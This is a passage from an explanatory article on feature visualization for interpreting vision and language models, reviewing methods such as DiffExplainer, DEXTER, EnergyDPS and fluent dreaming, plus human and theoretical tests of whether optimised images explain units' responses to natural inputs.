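MACO and the Fourier method get low ResNet50 scores, even though both maximise the network's own logit for the class, because raising one logit does not keep the others down. For example, MACO's picture of a Maltese dog received a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and 20% of being a coral reef.

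For 90 units inside ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues measured how often a generated image excited the unit more than a photograph drawn from the 50 that excite it most. This frequency, the AUROC, was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. Images from the Fourier method and MACO, which both maximise activation, therefore usually excited the unit less than the best photographs did. This is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage for optimised images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The two papers used different networks and settings, so a claim that optimised images are "super-stimuli" needs checking for each network.

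In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL's images above those of other methods, both for how well they fitted a class name and for how well they fitted the patches that excite a unit. The second task favours VITAL because VITAL builds its images from the statistics of such patches. A third task is more convincing because participants described each image in their own words, without hints. The median similarity between description and class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. VITAL still has trouble with complex scenes, such as a vacuum cleaner in a room, and participants had little confidence in its images of inner units.

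VITAL relies on the references already containing whatever the unit detects. If every reference photograph shows a face, VITAL will produce a face, even when the unit responds to a feature that could occur without one. The method produces clearer results but loses some of optimisation's ability to distinguish the features that excite the unit from those that merely occur alongside them.

### Searching through a diffusion model's prompts

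A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Because it has learned from a huge number of images, researchers can use it as the constraint. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise the prompt instead of the pixels. The gradient runs from the classifier back through the diffusion model to the vectors that represent the prompt, which need not correspond to any words. The search draws new noise at every optimisation step so that the final prompt works for many pictures.

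To test the search on a case with a known answer, the team trained a network to judge age from faces, using data in which each age group contained people of a single ethnicity. The resulting images showed those ethnicities. The team also asked 100 computer science students to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. The team's images averaged 3.08, against 2.40 for images made by optimising pixels directly. However, the search is unstable, and some random starts lead to unclear images.

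*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. BERT fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___", and the search adjusts vectors placed before the sentence to influence BERT's choices. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the method approximates it with the Gumbel-softmax. The gradient that reaches the vectors is still very weak. The method therefore also records the words that have worked best so far and trains BERT's choices toward them.

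To test the prompts, the team generated 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the class. The classifier relies mainly on "core" features, which belong to the object, for half of the classes, and on "spurious" features, which only accompany the object, for the other half, such as snow for a dog sled.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |
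| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |

Generating pictures from the class name alone does almost as well as the search when the classifier relies on the object itself, but the search helps when it relies on something the name leaves out. DiffExplainer scores low partly because the test turns its prompts into captions, which loses information that isn't in words. DEXTER's restriction to words limits it in a similar way. When 100 participants compared the two methods' pictures with the regions a classifier attends to, they preferred DEXTER for context and meaning but DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour.

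### Sampling from a tilted distribution

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that relying on prompts is limiting because many units respond to patterns that no prompt describes. Its method, EnergyDPS, still uses the diffusion model but without a prompt, and produces a distribution of images instead of a single best one.

Let *p(x)* be the probability of an image among natural images. The method looks for a distribution *q* whose average activation is at least some level *m* and which otherwise stays as close to *p* as possible. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all images of *q(x)* log(*q(x)*/*p(x)*), measures the distance. Give the activation requirement a Lagrange multiplier *β*, and give the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 a multiplier *c*. Setting the derivative with respect to *q(x)* to zero yields

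log(*q(x)*/*p(x)*) + 1 − *βf(x)* − *c* = 0

and therefore

*q(x) = p(x) · exp(βf(x)) / Z*

where the constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the natural distribution "tilted" toward images that excite the unit, and *β* controls how steep the tilt is.

To see what *β* does, suppose there are three kinds of image. Ordinary photographs make up nearly all of *p* and give an activation of 0. Striped photographs have a probability of 0.001 and an activation of 10. Noise patterns have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and an activation of 30.

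| *β* | Ordinary | Striped | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 12.9% | about 0 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | about 0 |
| 2 | about 0 | 29.8% | 70.2% |

At *β* = 0 the samples contain no information about the unit. At *β* = 1 an analyst could correctly infer from them that, among photographs, the unit responds to stripes. At *β* = 2 the activation outweighs the prior and the samples are mostly noise. The right *β* depends on which inputs the definition must cover, because *β* sets how rare an input can be and still count as evidence.

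A search with a penalty is closely related, because maximising *f(x) − λR(x)* finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(*f(x) − λR(x)*), with the penalty acting as a rough model of natural images. The peak of a distribution can be very different from a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. An image at the peak may likewise be extreme in a way that hardly any natural image is.

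EnergyDPS changes how the diffusion model removes noise. At each step the model predicts the finished picture, and the method computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that prediction and adjusts the picture to increase the activation. The paper compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, an image model, tuning each method to reach about the same activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92, and two AI raters also put EnergyDPS first. Matching the activations makes the comparison fair, but the raters judged how clear the concept was and could not tell whether it was the one the unit responds to.

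### What a stronger prior can hide

The more information about natural images a method uses, the more natural its pictures look, and the harder it is to tell which parts of a picture come from the unit. Pennisi and colleagues give an example with CaffeNet, an older image classifier. An earlier method, which searched among the outputs of a generator trained on the same kind of photographs as the classifier, produced bees for the class "bee". DiffExplainer, which can draw on a wider range of pictures, produced flowers for "bee" and the American flag for "flagpole". The earlier method's pictures looked like what an analyst would expect, so they did not show that the classifier was also using the surroundings.

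The flowers show that flowers raise the score, but the classifier may still respond to bees, and a photograph of a bee might raise the score more. Since DiffExplainer's search sometimes settles on a weak maximum, an analyst should compare the unit's activations on flower and bee pictures before calling it a flower detector.

An experiment with EnergyDPS shows that a unit's activation does not fully determine the content of the generated picture. The researchers added a second goal, that the picture should match a fixed text prompt, and increased its weight while holding the unit's activation between about 16 and 18. The pictures changed visibly. A diffusion model's prior can affect the content in the same way, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that its prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that looks unnatural.

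MACO's weaker prior has a version of this problem, because a unit that really responds to fine texture may need an image with more high-frequency energy than the method allows. It is sensible to visualize the same unit under both a weak prior and a strong one, since content that appears under both is more likely to come from the unit.

### Why adversarially trained networks give clearer pictures

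Instead of constraining the search, one can change the network. Adversarial training minimises the network's error on the worst small change to each training image:

minimise over the weights: E[max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(*x + δ*, *y*)]

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained networks in this way, then altered images to maximise the activation of units in the last layer before the output, with no penalty and no random movements. The resulting images showed recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs. For a given unit, the same concept appeared whether the search began from noise or from a photograph, and it also appeared in the test photographs that excited the unit most. In ordinary networks, the same procedure gave abstract patterns or barely changed the starting image.

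The linear unit above suggests why. In an ordinary network, thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large activation. Adversarial training penalizes this sensitivity, so the search can raise the activation only through large changes that people can see. Engstrom and colleagues found support for this when they tried to make one photograph produce the last-layer activations of an unrelated one. They came close in an ordinary network while hardly altering the picture, but in the adversarially trained network they had to allow changes much larger than those it had been trained against.

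These pictures are easier to trust because they don't depend on an outside model of natural images. But the assumption is still there, in the network's training rather than in the search, so the pictures may not describe an ordinary network, which can rely heavily on the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found. This also affects the results for diffusion models, since the students in DiffExplainer's study rated images made for an adversarially trained network.

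### Text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search can't adjust a token gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. It can gradually adjust the vectors that the model turns tokens into, but the resulting vectors usually lie between those of real tokens, and replacing each one with the nearest real token can eliminate the unit's activation.

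Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore search among the tokens themselves, using a method adapted from adversarial attacks. They maximise the activation minus *λ* times the text's cross-entropy, which is the average surprise of a language model at each successive token. Its exponential, the perplexity, is low for fluent text. Since nobody knows in advance how much fluency a unit needs, they run eight values of *λ* at once:

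1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Use the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacements at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at random from these lists.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each value of *λ*.
5. Repeat 300 times, restarting from a single prompt every 30 rounds to escape local maxima.

The gradient can only suggest candidates, because it describes infinitesimal changes and swapping a token is a large change. Every candidate has to be run through the model, which makes the search slow. One search takes about 200 seconds for one neuron.

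The output is a range of prompts from fluent to garbled. Here are four for a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, an open language model:

| Perplexity | Activation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.05 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting |
| 82 | 2.59 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap |
| 549 | 4.71 | HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In |
| 156,520 | 6.71 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent |

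For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile typically have a perplexity of about 40, and few exceed 365. The strongest prompt is therefore far outside ordinary text, and the concept it expresses is hard to identify.

The method was more informative about a neuron in layer 10. Over 60 runs, it showed that the neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly still to combinations such as "ie example, if". At ordinary levels of fluency, the best prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest passages among 500 million tokens of the Pile. But only activations above 5 reliably indicate such phrases. Below that level the neuron responds to many other things, so a definition based on the optimised prompts would be wrong for those weaker responses. The maximum activation in a run also ranged from 2.4 to 10.2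 depending on the random start, so a single run can miss what a neuron responds to.

Thompson and colleagues also compared optimised inputs with passages found by searching 100 million tokens of the Pile, using random directions in the model's activation space as targets. The optimised inputs activated these directions more strongly when there was no limit on fluency. When they required a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the limit for ordinary text, the best natural passages tended to produce slightly stronger activations.

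## Testing optimised images against natural ones

An optimised image is only one input that excites a unit, and it may not show how the unit responds to photographs. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing how a network processes the two kinds of image, by proving what a function's maximum reveals about its other values, and by asking people to predict units' responses to photographs. Most of these tests appeared between 2020 and 2024 and used the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*. They are now partly out of date, because newer methods produce different images and have undergone only some of the same tests.

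### Comparing activations layer by layer

If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should excite many of the same units across the network's layers as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They visualized units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so it is already known what the unit should detect.

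The check compares the activations that two images produce at each layer of the network, using Spearman correlation, which ranks the activations within each list and then correlates the ranks. The lists (2, 0, 7) and (30, 1, 90) have a correlation of 1, because the third unit is highest and the second is lowest in both. A visualization can therefore produce far larger activations than a photograph and still have a correlation of 1 with it. Two unrelated orderings have a correlation near 0.

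A raw correlation is hard to interpret, since even pictures of unrelated things excite some of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it using two comparisons between photographs:

score = (*r* − *r*_different) / (*r*_same − *r*_different)

Here *r* is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, *r*_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and *r*_different is the average for photographs of different classes. Suppose that at some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.6, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.2, and a cat visualization and a cat photograph at 0.24. The score is (0.24 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1, which means the visualization's correlation with the cat photograph is only a tenth of the way from the value for unrelated photographs to the value for two cat photographs.

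The team picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and the largest produces 802,816 activations for each image. The team estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of different classes are to each other. The scores rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the search had maximised a unit in the last layer. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

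The low scores don't seem to arise simply because the network treats any unfamiliar image differently. To test this explanation, the team computed new reference values from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers make noticeably more mistakes on it, and NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. In both collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to one another than visualizations had been to photographs, except in the last few layers. The control is imperfect because it compared unfamiliar photographs with one another, whereas the original check compared two kinds of image. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have been a closer match.

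### Several routes to the same unit

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their measurements support the narrower claim that visualizations and photographs reach the same class unit through different activations in the earlier layers. A last-layer unit combines many features, and different combinations can produce the same total. If a "cat" unit adds up the outputs of an ear detector and a whisker detector, a picture full of ears will excite it, and so will a photograph with two ears and some whiskers. The picture of ears then correctly shows one feature that excites the unit but leaves out the other.

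A visualization can even get a low correlation because it is accurate. Suppose that a middle layer has six units and that the "airplane" unit simply adds the outputs of the first two:

| Unit detects | Photograph of an airplane | Rank | Visualization | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 5 | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Engine | 4 | 3 | 25 | 5 |
| Sky | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Petal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
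| Paw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The "airplane" unit's activation is 9 for the photograph and 55 for the visualization. The visualization shows exactly the two things that affect its activation, yet the Spearman correlation between the two images is −0.43, mainly because the photograph contains sky and clouds. Two photographs of airplanes would resemble each other partly because of the sky. Images are optimised mainly to separate causes from whatever accompanies them, and that separation can lower the score in this check.

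A misleading visualization can also pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network trained on pictures where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualization of cows on grass would pass, although the cows are irrelevant to the unit. They therefore describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy visualization. The airplane example suggests it may not be strictly necessary either.

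Layout may also affect the scores. The 802,816 activations in the largest layer come from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so the correlation depends on where things appear as well as what they are. Photographs usually have their subject near the middle, while optimised images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame. Backgrounds and layout probably don't fully explain the low scores, though. A score near 0 means that a visualization of an airplane resembles photographs of airplanes no more than a photograph of a flower does, and the scores stayed that low well into the middle of the network.

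Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass the check automatically, since the network processes them as it does other photographs. They would pass even if they suggested the wrong concept, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for a BERT neuron could. The check can therefore expose a difference in processing, but it can't show that photographs give the better definition.

Görgün and colleagues provide some related evidence for newer methods. They compared a ResNet50's activations, in the layer just before the output, for optimised images and photographs of five dog breeds. Images from the Fourier method formed a single cluster away from all the photographs, whereas VITAL's images fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed. Since VITAL matches activations by design, a good result on a layer-by-layer check would mainly confirm that the optimisation had worked.

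### Why the maximum does not determine the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy on photographs barely changes. Most networks have not been tampered with, so the more general question is how much anyone can infer from a visualization of a network they know little about.

To make this precise, the team assumed a perfect search, which returns the input where a unit's activation *f* is highest, the input where it is lowest, and both activations. Someone then uses this information to predict *f(x)* for a new input *x*. An easy strategy is to always guess the midpoint of the two activations. If activations range from 0 to 1, the guess is always 0.5 and the error is never more than 0.5. This strategy doesn't use what the images show, so the images are informative only if they allow a better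 prediction.

Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why they may not:

*f₁(x)* = 0 up to *x* = 0.5, then 2*x* − 1

*f₂(x)* = 2*x* up to *x* = 0.5, then 1

| *x* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f₁(x)* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *f₂(x)* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so a search can return the same answer for both. At *x* = 0.5, however, one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both, and any other prediction is wrong by more than that for one of them. (Each function also reaches its minimum or maximum at other points, but giving the flat stretches a very slight slope removes these ties and hardly changes the values.)

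The theorem generalises this example. Take any rule for turning a visualization into predictions, and any function *f* from a broad class such as neural networks. The same class then contains a function *f′* with exactly the same visualization, for which the rule's largest error is at least

(*f′*_max − *f′*_min) / 2

This is the error that the midpoint strategy already guarantees. A second theorem covers an easier task, which is to say whether *f(x)* lies closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The results depend on what the analyst knows about the function beforehand:

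| What the analyst knows about *f* | Can predict *f(x)*, exactly or approximately | Can tell whether *f(x)* is nearer the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
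| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never bends downward | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the visualization cannot guarantee a correct prediction, but a prediction may still be right. The theorem is slightly weaker for convex functions, because the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

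Even a linear function with several inputs can't be identified from just the images that minimise and maximise it. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compare the functions *x₁* and 1 − *x₂*. Both are 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), so a search can return those two images for either function. But at (1, 1) the first function is 1 and the second is 0.

This failure occurs because the only limit on the search is the range of each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a different constraint can help. If the search for the maximum of 3*x₁* + 4*x₂* considers only images of length 1, the answer is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same proportions as the weights. That answer and the maximum value of 5 together determine the whole function. The constraints that researchers add to make images look natural can therefore also carry information, but units deep inside a network are far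 from linear, and no comparable guarantee exists for them.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem describes the worst case. It proves that every function has a misleading partner, but not that training ever produces one. If training nearly always produced functions like *f₁* rather than *f₂*, an analyst who assumed *f₁* would usually be right.

Geirhos and colleagues accept this and treat the average case as an open problem. They respond that the counterexamples are very simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones. How often trained units resemble them depends on the data and the training method, and nobody has a theory of this.

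The theorem also differs from practice in measuring the error on the worst possible input, which matters little for a definition that only has to cover natural inputs.

The theorem is also no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. Two functions can agree on the ten photographs that produce their highest activations and disagree on nearly all the rest. Top photographs, like optimised images, show the analyst only extremes, so the analyst has to test the definition on inputs with moderate activations.

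The theorem also doesn't rule out that people will learn something useful from visualizations of real units. Testing whether they do means asking them to make predictions.

### Choosing the more exciting photograph

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, describes the first such experiment on units inside a network instead of its final output. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit of Inception-V1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the strong activation. They also saw reference examples of what activates the unit strongly and what activates it weakly, which were optimised images in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. The team had intended the reference photographs as a simple baseline that optimised images should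 beat.

Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% |
| Optimised, several of each kind | 82% |
| Photographs, several of each kind | 92% |
| One optimised image that excites the unit | 65% |
| One photograph that excites the unit | 73% |

People answered wrongly 18% of the time with optimised images and 8% of the time with photographs. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the optimised images clearly helped, but less than photographs did. When people answered correctly, they took 3.7 seconds longer on average with optimised images and felt less sure. Neither familiarity with neural networks nor choosing units that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret made a significant difference. The second result matters because published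 visualisations are often hand-picked, and those might have been the only ones that work.

Accuracy drops more between several reference images and one than it differs between optimised and natural images. Papers often illustrate a unit with a single optimised image, and a reader who relies on it has an accuracy of 65%, which is not far above guessing.

This task favours photographs, however. The reference photographs and the ones participants choose between both come from the extremes of the same collection, so they may share objects, backgrounds and colours. If every reference shows a dog on a lawn, a participant can pick the photograph of a dog on a lawn without knowing whether the unit responds to the snout or the grass. The result shows that photographs help people predict responses to similar photographs, which is a real use of a definition, but it is weaker evidence that people have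 understood what causes the response.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The same group designed a second task to deal with this objection. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different area. The researchers had tried every position and kept the two where the square reduced the activation most and least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

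Both copies show the same scene, so participants can't choose between them by general resemblance to the references. They have to work out which part of the photograph affects the unit. If optimised images isolate the causes of a unit's activity, they should have an advantage over natural images in this task.

Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image, or none. One group saw photographs in which everything was blurred except the most important patch, which the researchers had located by the same covering method. The team also worked out how often some simple rules would give the right answer without any information about the unit:

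| References or rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: choose the copy where the main object stays visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy where the square covers the plainer area | 63% |

People scored 60% without references because they could make educated guesses, for example that units in an image classifier tend to respond more to objects than to empty sky. The 67% should therefore be compared with 60% rather than with the 50% expected by chance, which means the references raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, which suggests that carelessness was not the main reason for the low scores.

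Photographs no longer had an advantage in this task, but optimised images did not show the expected advantage either. Even the blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch, helped no more than the others. Perhaps all the references were about equally informative, or perhaps the task was too coarse to reveal the differences. A large square often covers several features, and in some pairs the two squares had nearly the same effect on the activation. People tended to do better where the effects differed more.

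The results also varied widely between units. A few units were easy with any kind of reference, many were close to the average, and for one unit people did clearly worse than chance. The 67% average therefore combines units that people can interpret with units they can't, and doesn't describe a typical level of partial understanding.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used Inception-V1, a 2014 network for which researchers had tuned the visualization method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the earlier task of choosing between two photographs to nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. The study tested 767 units with more than 1,900 online participants. Each trial showed nine reference images that strongly excite the unit and nine that have the opposite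 effect.

With photographs as references, people answered about 80% of trials correctly for every network. The larger and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Optimised images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both, and they tended to help less for more accurate networks. The comparison leaves out the two vision transformers because the researchers found no generally accepted way to make optimised images for them at the time.

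A poor search can't easily explain the result. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each unit and accepted only optimised images that excited it at least as strongly as the strongest photographs. One of the networks was adversarially trained, which makes optimised images look clearer. Its optimised images helped people considerably more than those from the ordinary version of the network, but photographs still helped much more.

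Participants also rated their confidence. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw optimised images. An analyst's confidence in an interpretation based on an optimised image is therefore weak evidence that the interpretation is correct.

The team then repeated the task for two networks, replacing the most extreme ImageNet photographs in the question with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Performance fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with optimised images, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do.

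Trained networks also show the weakness that the theorem points to. People who have seen only the top of a unit's range, in photographs or in optimised images, know little about the rest. The task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the extreme and to another lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and a smooth tail, with no separate group of very strong responses. This makes such a difference less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the content of the photographs can change gradually along the tail.

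Geirhos and colleagues used people's answers for 84 units of Inception-V1 to test another consequence of their theory, that simpler units should be easier to interpret from a visualisation. They started from photographs that strongly excited a unit, optimised them further, and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. A linear unit's gradient is the same everywhere, so it would not turn. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were easier for people to interpret (the correlation between the angle and the share of correct answers was −0.36). But a second measure, how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's performance. The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

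### Newer methods on the same tests

The human experiments say little about MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS, whose images look quite different from those of the Fourier method. Researchers have since put the first two through the task with covered photographs, but with fewer comparison groups:

| Experiment | Optimised images | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Fourier method | Yes | Yes |
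| *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* | Fourier method | Yes | Yes |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Fourier method | Yes | No |
| MACO experiment | Fourier method, MACO | No | Yes |
| VITAL experiment | Fourier method, MACO, VITAL, DeepInversion | No | No |

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment on three networks in which MACO's images helped people more than the Fourier method's did. But the experiment can't show whether MACO's images are as useful as a handful of photographs.

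Görgün and colleagues gave the task to 42 people, using nine inner units and four class units of a ResNet50. For the inner units, people chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL's images (120 of 126 answers), 89% with MACO's (112 of 126) and 87% with the Fourier method's (110 of 126). VITAL's lead over MACO was therefore eight answers. For the class units, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%.

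The 87% for the Fourier method is 20 percentage points higher than in the original experiment, which used the same general kind of image. The network and the units were different, and with only nine inner units, a few easy ones would raise the average substantially. No group was tested without references, so it is impossible to tell how much VITAL contributed to the 95%. People might have scored anywhere from 60% to 85% by guessing sensibly.

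The lack of a comparison with photographs matters especially for VITAL, because the analyst must already have reference photographs to make the image. The image is worth making only if it helps people more than those references do, for example by removing a background they share. Testing a group that saw only the references would show whether it does.

The ratings of EnergyDPS did not test whether people can predict a unit's responses from its pictures. However, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues on theoretical grounds against relying on photographs above an activation cutoff. Strong activations are rare, so most photographs that pass a high cutoff pass it narrowly, and a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them. The paper proves that, for the same average activation, the tilted distribution behind EnergyDPS is at least as close to the natural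 distribution as the distribution of inputs above a cutoff.

In a simulation with an average score of 7, the tilted distribution was 0.51 away from the natural distribution and the cutoff distribution was 0.62 away, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The argument applies more to random samples from above a cutoff than to the very strongest photographs, which are the ones participants saw in the experiments. It also doesn't address what people can learn from the pictures. A set can be closer to the natural distribution and still leave an analyst unable to predict how the unit will respond to the next photograph.

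## Making example pictures with an image generator

An analyst who optimises an image for a unit must then find a word for the result. With an image generator, the analyst starts by naming a concept, such as "striped", and then generates pictures of it. The pictures can help to find the concept inside a network or to check a unit's existing label.

### From a set of pictures to a class score

Kim and colleagues used their concept activation vectors, which come from a linear classifier, to measure how much a concept matters to a class, for example whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra". Let *h* be the logit of the class, as a function of one layer's activations *a(x)*, and let *v* be the concept direction, with length one. The sensitivity of the class to the concept on a photograph *x* is

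*S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v*

The sensitivity is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along *v*. If the gradient for a zebra photograph is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra logit. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of the class's photographs with a positive sensitivity. An irrelevant direction should score about 0.5, so Kim and colleagues keep a concept only if a t-test over repeated training runs shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

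The classifier's vector can separate two sets of pictures well without pointing in the concept's direction. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of two units, while lighting adds the same varying amount to both. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the lighting, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1), even though the concept changes only the first unit. The difference of means is (1, 0) if the lighting is the same on average in both sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde et al., 2025) proposes "pattern-based" vectors for this reason. For a simple yes-or-no concept, these are the difference of means.

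### What changes when a model draws the examples

Generated pictures are quick to make and don't require a labelled collection. Astolfi and colleagues needed 5 to 10 minutes on a desktop computer to make the 200 pictures for one concept. An analyst can also control the content, for example by asking for the same animal in a field and on a beach.

The prompt becomes part of the definition. For objects, Astolfi and colleagues asked for natural lighting and "minimal background distractions", and for textures they asked for a close-up with "realistic, rich, colorful surfaces". A direction for "striped" made from such close-ups may partly represent vivid colour. The generator adds its own biases, such as a recurring style, typical poses and a single sense of an ambiguous word. Making more pictures doesn't solve this, because averaging keeps whatever the pictures share.

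### Generated and photographed directions compared

Few studies have compared the two kinds of direction, and the two main ones come from overlapping teams. Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, generated pictures with versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models, and filtered out faulty ones automatically. They then measured the cosine similarity between the generated and photographed directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The paper's supplement gives the results for 34 concepts, including these:

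| Concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The same, fine-tuned on a few photographs | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloister | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Honeycombed | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Taxi sign | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Striped | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Fin | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Pen | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Average of all 34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Chance differences between sets of pictures explain little of the gap for taxi signs, since directions from different subsets of the photographs had a similarity of 0.93. The jump for pens and stripes after fine-tuning suggests that the generator could already draw both, but that its versions looked different from those in the photographs. Campi and colleagues conclude that the method works best for simple concepts such as textures, but "striped", which did badly without fine-tuning, and "cloister", which did well, are clear exceptions.

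Astolfi and colleagues used newer generators and 41 concepts. The average similarity was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Similarity again varied widely between concepts, from at least 0.71 for "honeycombed" to at most 0.31 for "cast iron".

The team also used CLIP to compare the pictures themselves. The average similarity was 0.74 between photographs of the same concept and 0.67 to 0.71 between generated pictures and photographs, so a generated picture was almost as close to a photograph as another photograph was. But generated pictures had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.91 with one another, so their main shortcoming was a lack of variety.

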